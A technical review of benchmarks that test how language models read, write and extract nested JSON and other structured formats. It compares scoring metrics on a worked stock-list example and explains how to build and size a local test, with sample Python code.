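| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.1% | 93.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 72.3% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1% | 95.3% | 92.1% |

These scores don't measure how newer models handle long documents, because each collection had only about eight documents. The filters were also deliberately tricky. For example, a MongoDB filter for values greater than null returns nothing. The sheet of rules helped three of the models a great deal, so much of the difficulty was in knowing MongoDB's rules, and less was in reading JSON.

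The nearest evidence on length comes from *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen 3.6 (35B) and Gemma 4 (31B) on long lists of records. The questions, such as whether more than 100 different users had reported an error, each had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. On the 94 questions that fitted into 150,000 tokens, the best direct method scored 57.4% for Qwen and 79.8% for Gemma. On a larger set of 1,200 questions about the same collection of records, both models scored 100% with code. Writing the programs took Qwen an average of 1,260 output tokens per question and Gemma 209.

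Each of those records came with a user and a category label, which a program can use easily. If the model had to judge from free text whether each message reports an error, the messages would need labels before a simple program could count them.

Newer models also seem better at writing code that runs. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared tool calls written as Python scripts with JSON calls. Scripts lowered accuracy by roughly 20 to 27 points for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, because these models wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed real line breaks. The three GPT-5.6 models did not have this problem and gained 4 to 11 points with scripts. The study tested making calls, not parsing the responses, but a parsing script with the same escaping mistake would also fail.

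A model with access to a command line can combine both methods by reading a few records, writing a program, and then reading the records the program finds. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) kept prompts short and let Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inspect long inputs through a command line. They report little or no loss of accuracy. Their tasks were mostly prose and software, so the result is encouraging for long JSON files but doesn't show how accurately models handle them.

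Code that runs may still not do what the user asked. On 28% of the items in MongoBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro never ran a filter that passed the check against the original, and it got about 22 of the 300 items wrong in this way per run. In one case, it added quotation marks inside a key, so the filter looked for a field that didn't exist. The database correctly returned nothing, and the model gave that as its answer after eight more attempts. An empty result, like the total of 0 for York, is a good reason to compare the program's field names and types with a few records before trusting the result.

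## Benchmarks of structural fidelity and how to build a test

Two benchmarks can give the same output very different scores because they count mistakes differently. The easiest way to see this is to score one small document by hand.

### How eight scores treat a misplaced record

Here is a stock list for two sites:

```
{"Leeds": {"bolt": {"bin": "07", "qty": 40},
           "nut": {"bin": "12", "qty": 25}},
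 "York": {"washer": {"bin": "31", "qty": 60}}}
```

Suppose one model moves the nut record to York:

```
{"Leeds": {"bolt": {"bin": "07", "qty": 40}},
 "York": {"nut": {"bin": "12", "qty": 25},
          "washer": {"bin": "31", "qty": 60}}}
```

A second model leaves everything at the right site but swaps the contents of the bolt and nut records:

```
{"Leeds": {"bolt": {"bin": "12", "qty": 25},
           "nut": {"bin": "07", "qty": 40}},
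 "York": {"washer": {"bin": "31", "qty": 60}}}
```

Both outputs satisfy the schema, which requires each site to hold named parts and each part to have a text label for its bin and a whole number for its quantity.

| Score | What it measures | Nut moved | Records swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parse rate | outputs that a parser accepts | 100% | 100% |
| Schema compliance | outputs that also satisfy the schema | 100% | 100% |
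| Value preservation | reference values that appear anywhere in the output | 100% | 100% |
| Key matching | reference paths that exist in the output | 67% | 100% |
| ROUGE-L | words that the two texts share in the same order | 94% | 76% |
| Normalized tree edit distance | similarity of the two trees | 78% | 78% |
| Accuracy by path | reference values that appear at the right path | 67% | 33% |
| Exact match | outputs whose data equal the reference | 0% | 0% |

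The first three scores miss both errors, and key matching misses the swap. Accuracy by path is the value–path binding accuracy defined earlier.

*Structure-BiEval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates its tree score with the same formula as TEDS, the score for extracted tables. The formula is 1 minus the number of changes divided by the size of the larger tree, where each change inserts, deletes or renames one node. All three trees here have 18 nodes, counting one for the root, each key and each value. The swap takes four changes, one per wrong value. The move also takes four, two to delete the Leeds and York nodes and two to insert Leeds around the bolts and York around the other two records. Both outputs therefore score 1 − 4/18, or 78%.

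With 20 fields per record instead of two, the move would still take four changes. It would score 97%, although a third of the values would be under the wrong site. The order of keys also affects the score, because the method compares ordered trees, even though a JSON parser would return the same object in any order. With two fields per record, if the nut record came after the washers at York, the move would take ten changes and score 44%, unless the software sorted the keys first.

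Exact match detects both errors but can't distinguish one wrong digit from a ruined document. Accuracy by path shows how much is wrong, so it makes sense to report both metrics, together with the parse rate.

### Benchmarks of reading

*StrucText-Eval* (Gu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models read eight formats, including JSON, YAML, XML, CSV and LaTeX. A program builds a tree of meaningless keys and values, writes it in one of the formats, and works out the answer to a question. The 29 tasks include finding the most deeply nested object and detecting a syntax error. The regular set has 3,712 questions and the hard set has 2,088.

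The abstract reports that the best open models scored 74.9% on the regular set and 45.8% on the hard set, compared with 92.6% for people. The size of the drop is unclear because the two model scores come from different models and prompts. Llama 3.1 405B scored 74.9% with a prompt that told it to plan before solving, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 45.8% with a plain prompt. With the plain prompt, the 70B model's overall score on the regular set was 50.8%, which would make the drop only five points. But that total is suspect, because the model's scores on the eight formats ranged from 51.5% to 93.8%, and no average of those scores can be 50.8%.

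Qwen2 72B and GPT-4o also did better on the hard set after three worked examples, scoring 61.4% and 69.5% respectively. The human score comes from three of the authors, who wrote the question templates and spent about 17 hours each on 500 questions. Their score shows that the questions can be answered, but not how well an ordinary reader would do.

Gu and colleagues scored answers with ROUGE-L and counted any score below 0.75 as zero. Both faulty stock lists would meet that threshold. On a subset of the hard questions, GPT-4o scored about 51% by this measure and 40% by exact match.

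A bigger problem for studying nesting is that the hard set changes depth, width and length together. As depth and width each rise from 1 to 3, the average text grows from 573 to 102,531 characters. Accuracy falls, but any of the three could be the cause.

*HiBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on 39,519 questions about hierarchies, only 2,586 of which concern JSON. The JSON questions cover seven tasks, such as counting a node's children, finding the nearest common ancestor of two nodes, and giving the path to a node. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest JSON score, 77.7%, while GPT-4 scored 63.6% and the average was 49.9%. On the most complex JSON structures, the average was 37.0%.

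In *HiBench*, accuracy was 42.4% on JSON with realistic labels and 37.7% on JSON with shuffled or meaningless ones. The models evidently got some help from what the labels meant, which a parser never uses. A test built only from realistic documents will therefore tend to overstate how well a model follows the structure.

### Benchmarks of writing and conversion

*StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers 18 formats and 44 tasks with 2,035 items. More than half of the items ask for something visual, such as a web page or a diagram. The other 950 ask for text formats, either written from a description or converted from another format, such as YAML to JSON. GPT-4o had the highest overall average, 76.0%. On the text formats alone, GPT-4.1 mini scored highest at writing from descriptions (92.6%), and o1-mini scored highest at conversion (81.8%).

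Most models scored above 90% when writing JSON, CSV and YAML. TOML was much harder, and the open models averaged 8.6% on it. Models seem to write best in the formats they see most often, though the benchmark can't separate familiarity from the difficulty of the syntax.

For text formats, parsing counts for 20% of the score and a list of path rules counts for 80%. A rule such as `planet.moons[0].name` checks that the first moon has a name. Every type of rule the paper lists checks only that a key or column exists, although the paper describes the rules as covering values too. An output with the right keys and invented values could therefore get full marks. With one rule for each value in the stock list, the swap would score 100% and the move 73%.

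Models sometimes lose points for errors unrelated to the format being tested. *StructEval* required models to put their output between two special markers. When converting TOML to YAML, Phi-3-mini often garbled the closing marker, which lowered its YAML score.

Zhao and colleagues separate writing from understanding more cleanly. A program takes existing data and describes it in plain statements, for example that the node at `root/users/id` has the value "101". The model then has to write the data in a named format. As in JSONPlacement, the model is given every value and its place. They tested 15 open models on 800 items in nested JSON and XML and 3,000 tables in six formats.

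Their main content score is stricter than accuracy by path. It is the number of path–value pairs that the two documents share, divided by the number that appear in either, so a misplaced value counts twice. The moved nut record would score 4/8, or 0.50, and the swap would score 2/10, or 0.20. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.87 on nested data and 0.88 on tables, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.81 and 0.97. Fourteen of the 15 models did better with JSON than with XML.

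Accuracy fell sharply beyond three levels of nesting. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.93 on simple items and 0.69 on nested ones, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.94 to 0.31. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training in step-by-step reasoning may weaken a model's memory for nested containers. R1's drop may instead be due to missing text. Its JSON and XML outputs shared fewer words with the reference than DeepSeek-V3.1's did (scores of 0.84 and 0.96). Wrong nesting alone would leave the words in the output, so R1 probably cut some documents short or omitted parts of them.

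The benchmark also includes a case in which a model wrote the balance 20,590.90 in CSV without quotes, so a parser split it at the comma into 20 and 590.90 and moved the later fields one column to the right. The output scored 0.96 on BLEU, which measures overlap between short runs of words, but its content score was 0.57.

### Benchmarks of extraction from prose

Extraction is closer to what many developers want from a model, because the input is an email or an article and the output is a record. Its results are also harder to interpret, because when a field is marked wrong, the model may have misread the prose, misplaced the value, or used different words from the reference.

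*DeepJSONEval* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,100 items with schemas three to seven levels deep. The texts are long summaries that a language model compiled from web pages on subjects such as films, athletes and vehicles. The leaderboard percentages correspond to 525 items. Claude Sonnet 4 produced JSON that satisfied the schema for 99.0% of them, but only 57.9% of its outputs matched the reference exactly. Magistral Medium had the most exact matches, at 59.8%, but its lead of ten items is too small to rank the two models.

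Claude's exact-match rate fell from 69.5% on items with three or four levels of nesting to 52.6% on items with five to seven. The deeper items also had longer prompts, so the drop can't be attributed to depth alone. In the study of real tool responses, depth had no clear relation to accuracy.

*DeepJSONEval* includes an example of a model's faulty output for a record about a fitness band. The model wrote "4 GB" where the schema required the number 4, shortened "HarmonyOS 3.0", listed an invented app, and wrote the `Software` and `Dimensions` objects twice. Many parsers would hide the duplication by keeping only the second copy. The output also has two sensors where the reference has three, an error missing from the paper's list of mistakes.

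Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, used 995 emails in five office scenarios, such as requests for sick leave. They tested 22 open models and GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B tied for first place, with a field score of 0.96 and a document score of 0.52. The field score gives partial credit for near misses. The document score is

(correct / tests) × (1 − failed / tests),

where an output counts as correct only if everything in it is right. The two scores can differ enormously. Phi-3 3.8B had a field score of 0.95 and a document score of 0.01. It often failed to return usable JSON, and the field score apparently doesn't count those failures.

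The study is also a good test of schema enforcement. Adding the schema to the request as a constraint cut outright failures across all the models from 1,597 to 18, but the number of fully correct documents fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646. Nearly all the remaining errors were wrong values.

GPT-4o wrote the emails from the reference records, which limited how deeply the benchmark's schemas could be nested. Tenckhoff and colleagues tried deeper schemas but dropped them because the generated emails left out too many of the values. Nothing in the final set goes deeper than four levels.

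### The Structured Output Benchmark

The newest scores in this group are from April 2026. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, 209 about scanned documents and 115 about recorded meetings. The models received the scans and recordings as text transcripts. These are the results for the model with the highest accuracy by path on each source:

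| Source | Model | Valid under the schema | Accuracy by path | Whole answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Scanned documents | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Meetings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | below 1% |

On the Wikipedia questions, GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema 99.97% of the time but gave a completely right answer only 48.6% of the time. Enforcing the schema during generation had little effect on whether the values were right. In a test of three models on the meetings, it changed accuracy by path by −0.7 to +3.3 points.

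Singh and colleagues conclude that 17% to 31% of the values on the Wikipedia questions were wrong. This probably overstates the errors, because they require exact wording. "United States" counts as wrong if the reference has "American", as does a bare ISBN if the reference puts "ISBN:" before it. One of their examples asks whether two film directors had the same nationality. The full answer has six values, including a required text field called `reasoning`. If the benchmark scores that field like the others, a model that gets everything right but explains itself in different words scores five out of six, or 83%.

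Wording matters even more for the meetings, where some questions ask for decisions and tasks. One reference answer is "Write baseline for prototype", which could be phrased in many ways. Gemini's score rises from 23.7% to 46.4% when answers get partial credit for shared words. The meetings are also about eight times as long as the Wikipedia passages, so the low score reflects length, judgement and phrasing together, and a developer can learn little about structure from it.

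The benchmark treats every array as ordered, so the right items in the wrong order count as wrong. On the Wikipedia questions, it also sets accuracy by path to zero if the output's set of paths differs too much from the reference's. Under that rule, the moved nut record would score 0% and the swap 33%, although the swap puts more values in the wrong place.

The reference answers also contain mistakes. Singh and colleagues estimate from five samples of 100 records that about 3% of the Wikipedia records have an error. That hardly affects a comparison between models that score around 50%, but it would matter a great deal for two models that both score above 95%. The researchers' email addresses share a name with Interfaze-Beta, which ranked sixth overall.

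### Choosing between the benchmarks

The seven benchmarks vary different things, and most of their scores come from old models:

| Benchmark | Items | Among the newest models tested | What it varies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *StrucText-Eval* | 5,800 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | format, depth, width |
| *HiBench* | 39,519 | DeepSeek-V3, QwQ-32B | depth, width, meaning of labels |
| *StructEval* | 2,035 | GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3-4B | input and output format |
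| *Structure-BiEval* | 3,800 | DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking | format, depth, list length, special characters |
| *DeepJSONEval* | 2,100 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | depth, subject |
| *LLMStructBench* | 995 | Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B | scenario, prompt, schema enforcement |
| *The Structured Output Benchmark* | 5,324 | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | type of source |

Even GPT-5.4 is well behind the strongest models of December 2026. The old results are still useful for identifying hard tasks and scores that hide errors, but they are no basis for choosing a current model.

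*Structure-BiEval* tests escaping with a category full of symbols and escape characters, and QuoteBench tests quoting in shell commands on newer models. NeedleInATable and TABVERSE test positions in tables. None of the seven benchmarks in the table lists repeated keys within one object or a change of indentation alone among the things it varies. Other benchmarks may vary these, but both are easy to include in a local test.

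### Generating documents and answers

A local test can use the model, format and kind of data that a developer actually has. It is also cheap to build for reading, because a program can write the documents and a parser can supply the answers. This Python code makes a JSON document and one question:

```
import json, random

def record(fields, wraps):
    data = {f"f{j}": random.randrange(10**6) for j in range(fields)}
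    for level in range(wraps):
        data = {f"w{level}": data}
    return data

document = {f"r{i}": record(fields=4, wraps=2) for i in range(16)}
text = json.dumps(document)

node, path = json.loads(text), []
while isinstance(node, dict):
    key = random.choice(list(node))
    path.append(key)
    node = node[key]
```

At the end, `path` is the question and `node` is the answer. A path might be `r7`, `w1`, `w0`, `f2`. The same field names recur in every record, so the model can't find the value by searching for `f2`. The values are random numbers that seldom repeat, so it is easy to distinguish a value taken from the wrong path from one the model garbled or invented.

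The correct answer comes from parsing `text`, not from the original `document`. This catches serializer mistakes and makes the parser the standard, as faithful reading requires. Where parsers disagree, the developer should use the one in the real system and record its version.

### Changing one thing at a time

The hard set of *StrucText-Eval* shows what happens when depth, width and length grow together. To keep them apart, a developer can start from one baseline document and make each of these changes separately:

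| Factor | Change | What to hold constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | wrap each record in more single-key objects | number of values, and total tokens, by padding the shallow version |
| Width | use 4 records of 16 fields instead of 16 records of 4 | number of values and depth |
| Length | add unrelated records around the target | depth and fields per record |
| Format | serialize the same data as XML or YAML | data and question |
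| Delimiter-like content | replace letters in text values with quotes, braces, commas or tags | length of each text value |
| Repeated names | reuse names that were unique to one container | values and positions |

The padding for the depth test can go in one long text field that no question mentions. In the test of delimiter-like content, the version with plain letters is the control. Without it, a drop in accuracy might only mean that long text values are distracting. A fair comparison with CSV needs a flat table.

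The program should then give the model each document again with a different layout. For JSON, the versions could be compact, neatly indented and misleadingly indented. The program should parse each new version before using it to confirm that the data are identical. This part of the test doesn't work for CSV, where added spaces change the data.

Counting how often answers change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, is useful because these changes can cancel out in the average. This happened when researchers edited the spacing in program code.

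To test writing, the program can give the model flat records and ask for a nested document, as JSONPlacement does. A strict parser should first read the output and reject repeated keys rather than keep the last one. The developer can then compute the parse rate, exact match and accuracy by path. Running an extraction test on the same records, with the values embedded in prose, would show how much accuracy is lost to misunderstanding the text and how much to misplacing the values.

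### How many items are enough

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent items correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If a model answers 95% of 400 items correctly, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400), or ±2.1 points. Reducing it to ±1 point would take about 1,825 items. A test of three nesting depths needs 400 items at each depth for the same ±2.1-point precision. Twenty questions about one document aren't independent, because a single error in tracking its structure may make many of the answers wrong, so it is simplest to use one question per document.

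A strong model may make no errors on a test. If it answers all 400 questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75% (roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of questions). At that rate, a system that reads 10,000 files a day could give up to 75 wrong answers daily.

Layout tests can detect smaller differences because each document appears in both versions. Suppose a model gets 380 of 400 items right with compact JSON and 368 with indented JSON, a difference of 3 points. If 20 items were right only in the compact version and 8 only in the indented one, the margin on the difference is about ±2.6 points, so the effect is probably real. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would widen the margin to ±3.4 points and make the result inconclusive.

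The test also needs checking. A short program that parses the data and follows each path should score 100%, and if it doesn't, some of the questions or answers are wrong. The scoring code should give an accuracy by path of 67% for the moved nut record and 33% for the swap. After the first run, reading 20 or 30 of the model's failures will usually show whether it misread the data or only wrote the answer in a form that the scorer rejected.

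The test settings should match the real system, including the model version, the reasoning effort and any tools. A few repeated runs are worthwhile, since models can fail a task they completed correctly a moment earlier.
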